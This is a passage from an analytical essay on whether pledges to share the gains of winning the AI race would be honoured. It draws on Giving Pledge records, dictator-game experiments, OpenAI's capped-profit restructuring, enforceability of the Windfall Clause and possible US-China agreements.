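share given = total gifts / (total gifts + current wealth).

This measure lowers the scores of people whose remaining wealth grows quickly. The 32 were worth $908 billion in 2025, which implies they had about $237 billion in 2010. If they had given away an amount equal to everything they owned in 2010 and still had $908 billion left, they would have scored only 21%. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan had about $4 billion when they signed. They have since given an estimated $9.8 billion, more than twice that fortune, but they still had $173 billion in early 2025, so they score about 5%.

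Most of the big signers did give, but their wealth grew faster than they gave it away. The group's wealth rose by about 9% a year even after its gifts, so its members would have had to give away another 9% each year to stop getting richer. An AI winner's wealth could grow much faster, and the winner would have to keep raising its gifts just to share the same percentage. This is possible. MacKenzie Scott, who received $38 billion in her 2019 divorce from Jeff Bezos, had given away almost $19 billion by the end of 2024 and had $24 billion left. She gave another $7.2 billion in 2025, according to *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon the Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026).

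The estimates are also incomplete because some donors give anonymously. A living signer who has given 5% has not broken the pledge, since it allows signers to give the rest through their wills.

Much of the money has yet to reach a working charity. The 2010 signers have given an estimated $206 billion, of which $164 billion, or 80%, went to private foundations, mostly ones they or their families control. At least $5 billion more went to *donor-advised funds*, accounts whose donors get a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. The foundations of the living 2010 signers paid out more, a median of 9.2% in 2023.

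A donor who gives in these ways can no longer spend the money on personal luxuries but still decides who receives it and when. Zuckerberg and Chan do most of their giving through a company they own. Collins and colleagues report that the company shifted its grants away from racial justice while Meta, Zuckerberg's main company, was dropping its diversity policies. Groups that had relied on the grants could do nothing about the change.

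The pledge's organisers see the record differently. A spokeswoman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the pledge had created "new norms of generosity" and mobilised billions of dollars (*Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, 2025). In March 2026 its interim leader, Taryn Jensen, told Angelo that many signers had already met their commitments. Her claim doesn't fit the 2010 signers, but it may be truer of later ones, whom Collins and colleagues studied less closely. The organisers don't track who has given what, so they have published no figures that could settle the question.

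### When the promise comes due

Giving Pledge signers who have died are a better test, because they can no longer put off giving. Collins and colleagues found 22 such signers in the United States and estimated that they gave away an average of 43% of their wealth, including bequests. Eight gave at least half. Most of the others gave less, though some of the estates were still being settled.

Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune. Barron Hilton, the hotel heir, gave away 77% of his. David Rockefeller had planned to leave most of his wealth to charity, but trusts for his children held the majority of his $3.3 billion estate, and his gifts during his life and at his death came to about a third.

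Albert Ueltschi, who founded an aviation training company, had put about half of his assets in trust for his heirs before he died in 2012. His will left money to charity only if the United States had an estate tax when he died. The tax had lapsed in 2010, but Congress had since restored it, so charities received the money. Ueltschi had supported charities for the blind for decades and probably meant what he wrote in his pledge, but his estate would have given nothing to charity without the tax.

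The signers' overall record is better than that of people who kept everything, but it can't show how much the pledge changed, because many signers were already large donors. George Soros, who never signed, has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with Buffett's 30%, according to a Forbes estimate cited in Fortune (2026). Soros is one person, but his case shows that someone can give a great deal without having promised to.

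### Second thoughts

The pledge has also lost some of its appeal. Only four people signed in 2024 and 14 in 2025, while the number of billionaires kept rising. Peter Thiel, the technology investor, told the New York Times that he had "gently encouraged" signers to withdraw, and that most of those he had talked to regretted signing. In lectures that Reuters reported on in 2025, he recalled urging Elon Musk to withdraw, warning that his money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Gates.

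Thiel named nobody who had left on his advice, and no signer appears to have publicly renounced the pledge in 2025 or 2026. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, came closest when he said in 2025 that he was "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute, according to Entrepreneur's *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows*. Collins and colleagues put his gifts at just over $1 billion and his wealth at $162 billion. The letter from Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the pledge's website in 2024 without explanation.

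Neither man seems to have suffered much as a result. A signer who quietly does nothing suffers even less, which may be why so few bother to withdraw.

### Dividing money with a powerless stranger

Billionaires differ from other people in many ways, so we can't tell from their record how having power over others affects generosity. Economists study this effect in the laboratory with the *dictator game*. The experimenter gives one player, the dictator, a sum of money, any part of which they can share with a stranger. The stranger can't refuse, reply or retaliate, so a purely selfish dictator would keep everything.

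Most people share something when they play the dictator game. Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011) combined 616 versions of the game from more than a hundred papers and found that dictators gave away 28% of the money on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all away. This is direct evidence that people share even when nobody can make them.

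But dictators give far less when they have earned the money. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren had some dictators earn their $10 or $40 by answering questions from a business-school entrance exam. Fewer than a fifth of dictators gave nothing when the money was a windfall, compared with at least 70% when they had earned it. Among those who had earned it, the share giving nothing rose to about 95% when not even the experimenters could tell who gave what.

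Giving also depends on what else the dictator can do. John List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5 to divide. In some versions the dictator could also take money from the other player.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave anything |
|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% |
| Give up to $5, or take up to $1 | 35% |
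| Give up to $5, or take up to $5 | 10% |
| The same, after both players had worked for their money | 6% |

If dictators in the first version had given only because they wanted the stranger to have more, adding an option to take should not have stopped them. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar pattern in *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* and suggested that people in the standard game give partly because giving is the only action the game is set up for. When taking is possible, a dictator can feel decent by leaving the stranger's money alone. In List's last version, about two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took.

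People's generosity also depends on whether others know about their choice. In a 1994 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues, about two-thirds of dictators kept the full $10 when nobody, including the experimenters, could trace their choice. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) let dictators leave a $10 game with $9, in which case the stranger would never learn there had been a game. More than a quarter took the offer. They could have kept or shared the full $10 by staying, so they seem to have been paying a dollar to avoid disappointing someone.

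A company or state that wins the AI race will usually feel that it earned its gains, and it may be able to take from others as well as give. In dictator games, both conditions make people less generous. Being observed makes them more generous, and the winner will be highly visible unless it controls what others can find out about its wealth. On this evidence, a typical person in the winner's place might leave other people's property alone, keep the gains from AI, and regard that as fair.

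In dictator games, people give strangers more money when the strangers helped to earn it. A winner might likewise share more if it accepted that AI depends on what millions of people wrote and discovered, and so saw them as having earned part of the gains.

### What a small sum can tell

The stakes in these games are low, usually a few dollars or a day's wages. Within the range that researchers can afford, the size of the stakes may not matter much. A meta-analysis by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay (2019) found that players in dictator games give a slightly smaller share as the sum grows. But no experiment has tested how people share when the stakes are a trillion dollars or control of a country.

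Low-stakes experiments are more informative about very rich people, for whom sharing might really cost that little. In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy recruited Dutch people with more than €1 million and gave them €100 to divide with someone on a low income. The millionaires gave away about 71% on average, far more than people usually give in such dictator games. This is somewhat reassuring, given Yudkowsky's example of the billionaire who won't part with $77. But the researchers provided the €100 and put the choice directly to the millionaires, and they didn't ask them to share money they already had.

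The games also assign the role of dictator by chance, or to whoever does well on a short quiz. Players don't spend years competing for the role, and they hold it for only a few minutes. The Giving Pledge covers people who did compete for years, but a billionaire can't tax anyone, command an army or change the law. So the evidence doesn't cover ambitious people who gain great power.

### Whether power changes people

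One experiment came closer by varying how much power people had. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues let leaders decide how much they and their followers were paid. Some options raised the leader's pay but left the group with less in total. Among 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more ways to enrich themselves.

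In a second study, with 240 participants, the researchers followed leaders over repeated rounds. People who scored higher on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. If that holds outside the laboratory, a winner's good character is weaker evidence of how it will behave in its tenth year than in its first.

Other work suggests that power brings out existing differences between people. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. The two findings support different predictions, and neither has been replicated enough to settle how a head of state would behave.

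Research on wealth and class gives a further reason for caution. In *Having Less, Giving More* (2010), Paul Piff and colleagues reported that people of lower social class gave more to a stranger than people of higher class did, and newspapers widely repeated the idea that money makes people mean. Angelos Stamos and colleagues (2020) did not find the effect in two preregistered replications. Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle (2015) analysed large representative surveys and mostly found the reverse, with richer people more likely to donate and giving a larger percentage of their income.

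James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop deliberately misdelivered envelopes, some with visible cash inside, to rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Rich households returned more of them, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how badly poor households needed the money. This suggests that the two groups cared about strangers to a similar degree. Overall, becoming rich doesn't seem to make people much worse or much better. There is less evidence on power, and it is a little more worrying.

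### Who wins the race

Even if power changed nobody, the winner might not resemble the average person. Suppose that a fifth of the people who could end up leading in AI are ruthless, and that each of them is three times as likely to win as one of the others, because they cut corners on safety and keep every dollar for the race. The chance that the winner is ruthless is then

(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 43%,

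more than double the share of ruthless people in the field.

Whether ruthless people have this advantage depends on the contest. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017) had Indian students roll a die in private and paid them according to the results they reported. Students who reported implausibly lucky rolls were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in Denmark, where corruption is rare, and found that the honest students were the ones who wanted to join the public service. People seem to seek positions that reward their traits.

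An AI race could favour either generous or selfish leaders. A developer that gives away its money or slows down for safety has less to spend on computing power. But AI companies also compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about how the technology turns out, and a leader with a reputation for generosity may find it easier to hire them. This advantage goes to leaders who seem generous, whether or not they are. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was famous for planning to give away his fortune, which helped him win people's trust. The Giving Pledge removed him from its website after prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022, and a jury convicted him the next year.

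People who sign the pledge are a selected group. Only about 13% of American billionaires have signed, so a winner drawn at random from the very rich would probably have promised less.

### Who comes next

A generous winner will also be replaced eventually. Patell and Guest describe a type shift problem, in which a sincere government later turns aggressive. A generous government could likewise stop sharing. If each new leader has an 80% chance of continuing a sharing policy, and no successor revives it after it lapses, the policy has about a 51% chance of surviving three changes of leader and an 11% chance of surviving ten.

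Buffett's death on 1 December 2026 has begun the largest test so far of how well other people carry out a donor's promise. In 2010 he promised to give away more than 99% of his wealth. *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that he had donated at least $66 billion by the time he died and left about $157.5 billion, so around 70% of the total had not yet been given away.

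His commitment to give the money away never wavered, but his plans for it did. He had promised the Gates Foundation gifts for life, according to Lake (2026), in *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation*, and it had received more than $47 billion. In 2024 he decided that after his death a trust run by his three children would distribute the rest over about ten years, and only by unanimous vote. In July 2026 he dropped the Gates Foundation from his yearly gift and named four family foundations instead. He said that his children were ready to take over, though he also called Gates's past association with Jeffrey Epstein "distasteful". (Gates denies having known of Epstein's ongoing crimes.)

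The foundations must receive all the shares by the end of 2034, when Buffett's eldest child will be 81 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice*). That deadline covers only the transfer of the shares, whereas Buffett's 2010 letter had asked for the money to be spent within ten years of the settlement of his estate, with nothing kept in endowments. His children may well do that, since he trusted them completely and they have run foundations for decades. Still, the Gates Foundation's experience shows how little a recipient can rely on a promised gift that the giver is free to redirect, even when the giver is sincere.

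Other heirs have been slower. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen died in 2018 with $20 billion, having given away about $2 billion. Almost $1 billion more has gone to his foundation, which his sister now directs. Collins and colleagues could not tell whether she would give enough of the rest to fulfil his pledge.

Successors can also be more generous. Sultan Qaboos built the schools his father had refused to build. Fore (2026), in *Philanthropy leader at Warren Buffett and Bill Gates’ Giving Pledge says children*, reports a Giving Pledge leader's claim that many billionaires' children are pressing their parents to give faster. But these children do not yet control the money, and may feel differently when they do.

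In a company, the successor may be a board or a group of investors with no personal promise to keep. The pledges by Anthropic's founders cover their own shares and would not oblige later leaders to share the company's profits. A board can also fail to impose its intentions. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board was leaving. In a state, the successor may be an opponent who won office by promising to stop the gifts, as happened with American foreign aid in 2025.

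Feeney's foundation had given away all its assets by the time it closed in 2020, three years before he died, so his successors had nothing left to decide. He spent his final years in a modest apartment in San Francisco.

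## Whether later motives can replace earlier pledges

Chuck Feeney gave away his fortune voluntarily, and no one has forced the slower signers of the Giving Pledge to hurry. If a promise binds only people who want to keep it, a winner that never made one but is equally willing to share might share just as much, though that depends partly on what we compare.

### Five points of comparison

| | Ex ante pledge | Ex post motive |
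|---|---|---|
| Chance of any sharing | None unless the eventual winner signed | Some with almost any winner |
| Size of the share | Can be large, because promising costs little | Usually small |
| Who receives it | Whoever the pledge names | Whoever the winner likes, needs or fears |
| Withdrawal | Breaks a promise, and perhaps a contract | Breaks nothing |
| Effect on the race | Can calm rivals who believe it | Slight, because rivals can't count on it |

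Later motives are more likely than earlier pledges to lead to some sharing, because they don't depend on a developer having signed anything. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that directors who do their duty to shareholders should be less willing to sign the Windfall Clause the more likely they think a windfall is. The developers with the best chance of winning are therefore the least likely to sign. Signing could also lower a developer's chance of winning, since investors may prefer a competitor that will keep all its profits.

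Companies sometimes offer a share of a windfall without having promised one. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo and came to fear criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

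Pledges usually secure a larger share than later motives do. A country that might lose has reason to accept an even split, as the example with logarithmic values showed. A company can likewise promise a large part of profits that it will probably never earn. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall that would oblige it to pay $488 billion a year from 2060. They put the present cost of that promise at about $650 million, whereas after winning the firm would face the full bill every year.

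A pledge can also name people the winner would otherwise overlook, including foreigners, who would get little from a national tax. But a winner that gives later will know more about who has lost their income and what would help them. People who receive a share early can also make mistakes with it. Forethought cites Russia, which in the 1990s gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. A pledge meant to give people a lasting stake may need to stop them from selling it.

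Rivals decide how hard to race before anyone has won, so a later motive can influence them only if they can predict it. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100 units. If the winner keeps everything, winning is worth 100 units more than losing. If each has promised to give the loser 20 units and both trust the promise, the winner keeps 80 and the loser gets 20, so the difference is 60. If an honest developer thinks its rival has a 60% chance of paying, it expects 12 units from losing, and the difference is 68. A 50% chance of an unpromised gift of 0.1 units would leave the difference at almost 100.

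The Windfall Clause would narrow the gap between winner and loser less than a deal between rivals would, because the money goes to good causes. A winner with 100 units that gave 20 to charity would keep 80, and its rival would still get nothing.

### How much each might contribute

A rough calculation can combine the chance of sharing with its size. Let w be the chance that a signatory wins, k the chance that it then keeps its word, and s the share it promised. Let m be the chance that a winning non-signatory shares anything, and g the share it gives. On average, the winner gives away

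w × k × s + (1 − w) × m × g.

If signatories win with probability 0.4, keep their word with probability 0.6 and share 20% of the gains, pledges contribute an expected 0.4 × 0.6 × 20% = 4.8% of the gains. If non-signatories win with probability 0.6, share with probability 0.5 and give 0.1%, they contribute an expected 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1% = 0.03%. These figures are illustrative, and the 0.4 is generous, since no AI developer appears to have signed the Windfall Clause. The table changes one figure at a time.

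| Change | Contribution from pledges | Contribution from non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 0.03% |
| Signatories win only 5% of the time | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| Winning signatories keep their word only 10% of the time | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Winning non-signatories always share | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| Non-signatories that share give 1% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Non-signatories that share give 20% | 4.8% | 6% |

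The amount that non-signatories give matters most. If they were certain to share, their contribution would only double, but the amount they give could plausibly range from 0.1%, the portion of national income that the United States gave in foreign aid in 2025, to 80%, the portion of their shares that Anthropic's founders have promised. Non-signatories contribute as much as signatories when those that share give 16%.

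The chance that a signatory wins matters less unless it is close to zero, as it may well be now. With the other figures at their starting values, pledges contribute more than later motives if signatories have at least a 0.5% chance of winning.

The result changes if the aim is to keep everyone comfortable rather than to share as much as possible. After 1,000-fold growth, 0.1% of the economy would give everyone today's average income. If the winner controlled nearly the whole economy, a 0.1% gift from a non-signatory would be enough. The chance of getting that gift would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, compared with 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% for a sufficient gift from a signatory. So later motives could do more than pledges to prevent poverty in a very rich world. After only 100-fold growth, a 0.1% gift would fall far short, and pledges would matter much more.

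### OpenAI's capped profits

The calculation assumes that a winner either keeps its promise in full or pays nothing, but a developer can also renegotiate, as OpenAI's record shows. OpenAI said that the cap it adopted in 2019 limited its first investors to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. It expected to set lower caps for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million could receive $1 billion before the cap applied, as TechCrunch explained.

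OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a 100x cap would exceed 600x after ten years.

The October 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's nonprofit foundation about 26% of the company and rights to more, in place of whatever exceeded the cap. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received 27% and that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on capital. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), said that the nonprofit remained in control and would have major resources before AGI arrived.

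The change could help or hurt the foundation, depending on how well OpenAI does. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps would have limited investors and employees to $1 trillion in total. The table leaves out the foundation's rights to extra shares and any later dilution of its stake.

| Total returns from the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
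| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The foundation gains from the change if OpenAI is merely very successful. It loses most if OpenAI earns far more than the caps would have let investors keep, the case a windfall pledge is meant for. OpenAI gave up the most generous part of its promise as large profits were becoming easier to imagine.

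But the foundation went from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares by the end of the year, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly a dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end. It received the stake late in the year, and its grantmaking has since sped up. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that it approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

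Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the attorneys general of Delaware and California helped shape the new terms and obtained safety commitments, including a power for the nonprofit to veto new models. It also notes doubts about how well the safeguards will work and how fair the deal was. One reason for doubt is that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the body that should hold OpenAI to its promises is not very independent of it.

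A company that had never promised anything would probably not have put a quarter of its shares into a charity, so OpenAI's cap seems to have achieved a good deal even though it did not last. If, in the calculation above, signatories that break their word still paid a quarter of what they promised, or 5% of the gains, pledges would contribute another 0.4 × 0.4 × 5% = 0.8 percentage points, over 25 times what non-signatories contribute.

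### What a court could enforce

OpenAI set its cap in agreements with its own investors, but the Windfall Clause would be a contract with an outside distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would enforce it. The clause would be an ordinary contract if the distributor took on duties in return, such as setting up charitable programmes. Otherwise, it would resemble a promise to donate to charity, which courts have traditionally been willing to enforce. In a standard legal illustration, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five yearly instalments and dies after paying two, and the donor's estate owes the rest.

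Shareholders might ask a court to block the payments on the ground that directors were giving away the company's money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a court could find the shareholders had suffered the kind of harm that justifies an order. But they expect the court to refuse if the order would cancel the rights of an innocent third party. They cite a case about the sale of El Paso, an American energy company, in which the judge thought the shareholders would probably win but still declined to override the contract with the buyer.

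The firm might also try to avoid the clause by shifting profits to a subsidiary, paying them out as dividends first, or selling its AI to a company that never signed. A well-drafted clause would count subsidiaries' profits, and the law already requires a company to allow for its debts before it pays dividends. Selling would not help either, because the proceeds would count as profits. If the AI was worth $3 trillion and the clause took two-thirds of that, shareholders would need a price of at least $3 trillion to do as well as they would by keeping it, and the distributor would still get its $2 trillion.

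These arguments depend on the winner obeying courts. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that a firm with windfall profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest giving the distributor an ownership stake, making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court. The last measure might keep a lawsuit fair, but it would not help if the firm ignored the verdict.

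The Windfall Clause is most enforceable against a company that a government could also tax. The clause would still be useful in that case, because it could send money abroad when legislators would rather spend it at home, and it would give the distributor a claim that did not depend on the next election. But neither courts nor foreign tax collectors could force a state with a decisive strategic advantage to pay.

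### Leaving before and after the finish

A firm that signed a sharing pledge might want to withdraw once it learned it was ahead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, tested this in a game-theoretic model of developers under pressure to release AI before it is safe. In the model, firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw, even after learning each other's capabilities.

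A simple example, separate from their model, shows why a leader might want to stay in the pledge. Suppose it is sure to win 100 units unless the race ends in disaster, and has promised to give away 10%. The chance of disaster is 10% if it stays, because its rivals race less recklessly, and 25% if it leaves. Staying is worth an average of 0.9 × 90 = 81 units to the leader, and leaving is worth 0.75 × 100 = 75.

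Once the leader has won safely, the pledge can no longer protect it from a reckless race. The leader would then have 90 units if it paid and 100 if it did not. The finding by Bova and colleagues is encouraging evidence that a pledge would hold during the competition, but it concerns a firm that has learned it is ahead and has not yet won.

### Deals between states

No court could force the winning state to share its gains. Forethought considers several other ways to enforce a deal between the United States and China, most of which would use AI.

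The two countries could grow in step, so that neither gained a decisive strategic advantage. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small violations. This could work for the same reason that traders are honest when they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose the deal is worth 10 units a year to each side, and each values next year at 90% of this one. Keeping the deal is then worth 100 units. If cheating brings 30 units at once but retaliation cuts the value of every later year to 5, cheating is worth only 30 + 45 = 75. But if one act of cheating brought a decisive strategic advantage, the other side could not retaliate and the deal would collapse.

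The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach to arms control, limiting their defences against nuclear missiles so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Satellites and inspectors could check many of their weapons. Forethought's main concern is that a country could build up the most important AI technologies in secret.

A more modest deal would cover only the next 20 years or so, after which the parties would renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign when nobody knew what Antarctica's resources were worth. But the stronger side might demand better terms at the review. Both sides might race to be the stronger one by then, and the original deal could collapse.

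Countries could also use AI systems to bind themselves. A country might give an AI system the power to punish violations even when its leaders would rather not, or to damage its own assets if the country broke the deal. This would address the problem that a winner's interests change after it wins, because its leaders could no longer choose freely. But the other country would have to confirm that the system worked as described and had no hidden off switch.

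The most ambitious idea is a joint military force run by AI systems that both countries had designed to enforce the deal. People have never managed to create a world police force, partly because anyone who captured it would rule everyone else. Forethought thinks that jointly designed AI might be easier to verify and harder to corrupt. The countries could also gradually merge some of their functions, as European Union members merged their trade policies and, in many cases, their currencies.

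Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. It warns that the people in charge may find the most promising methods too strange and untested to trust. Those people would also have to build the methods before either side had won.

### What a promise adds to a motive

Without enforcement, a signatory that has won will keep its pledge only if it wants to, or if it needs or fears someone. The same reasons might lead a non-signatory to share. The Quebec Agreement, which Britain could not enforce, meant little once American leaders had lost interest in keeping it. So if winning removes every reason to share, it also removes every reason to honour an unenforced pledge.

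The earlier calculation can take this into account. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone can force a winning signatory to pay. In the other 80% of cases, it has the same 50% chance as a non-signatory of having a strong enough motive. The chance that it keeps its word is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6,

which is the figure used earlier.

| What holds the signatory to its word | Chance that it pays | Contribution from pledges |
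|---|---|---|
| Enforcement and motives | 60% | 4.8% |
| Motives only | 50% | 4% |
| Enforcement only | 20% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

In this example, later motives raise the contribution from pledges from 1.6% to 4.8% by helping signatories keep their promises. They contribute only 0.03% through non-signatories. Treating them as an alternative to pledges therefore overlooks most of their potential effect.

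The weak point is the assumption that a winner motivated enough to give 0.1% would also honour a promise to give 20%. If only a fifth of such winners would honour it, the chance of payment falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, and pledges contribute about 2.2%. A promise is therefore most useful if it makes a mildly generous winner give more than that winner would have given without it.

Naming an amount in a pledge may help by making a shortfall visible. A winner that gives 0.1% can call it generous if it promised nothing, but not if it promised 20%. Researchers could criticise signers of the Giving Pledge for being behind because the pledge asks for half of their wealth. In the 1960s and 1970s, leading American companies in an informal "5 percent club" gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. A typical large American company gives about 1%. The club's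 members may have been unusually generous to begin with, so the difference doesn't show how much the target achieved.

A promise also puts the winner's reputation at stake. Before its 2004 stock market listing, Google said it would give its foundation about 1% of its equity and profits in some form, and it followed through the next year. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which people gave more to charity after committing in advance, partly because people dislike losses and giving away money they have already promised feels less like a loss. But Google still needed customers, staff and investors when it kept that promise. Because of the power shift problem, a penalty that worries a company today might not matter to it after a decisive win.

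Pledges can weaken later motives too. People who have done something good sometimes feel freer to behave badly, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing a pledge might have this effect on a company. A pledge might also reduce public pressure for a tax that would have raised more. If a company's promise of 5% led legislators to drop a plan to take 20%, the public would receive less even if the company kept its promise.

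The most reliable addition is a legal claim, as long as courts still have power over the winner. A signatory can strengthen the claim by transferring part of what it promised before anyone knows who will win. Suppose signatories hand over shares worth 5% of any future gains now and promise the other 15% for later. The shares contribute 0.4 × 5% = 2% and the promise contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 15% = 3.6%, for a total of 5.6%, compared with 4.8% if signatories only promise the full 20%. If the winner later has no motive to pay and nobody can make it, the shares still contribute 2%, provided the winner cannot cancel them.
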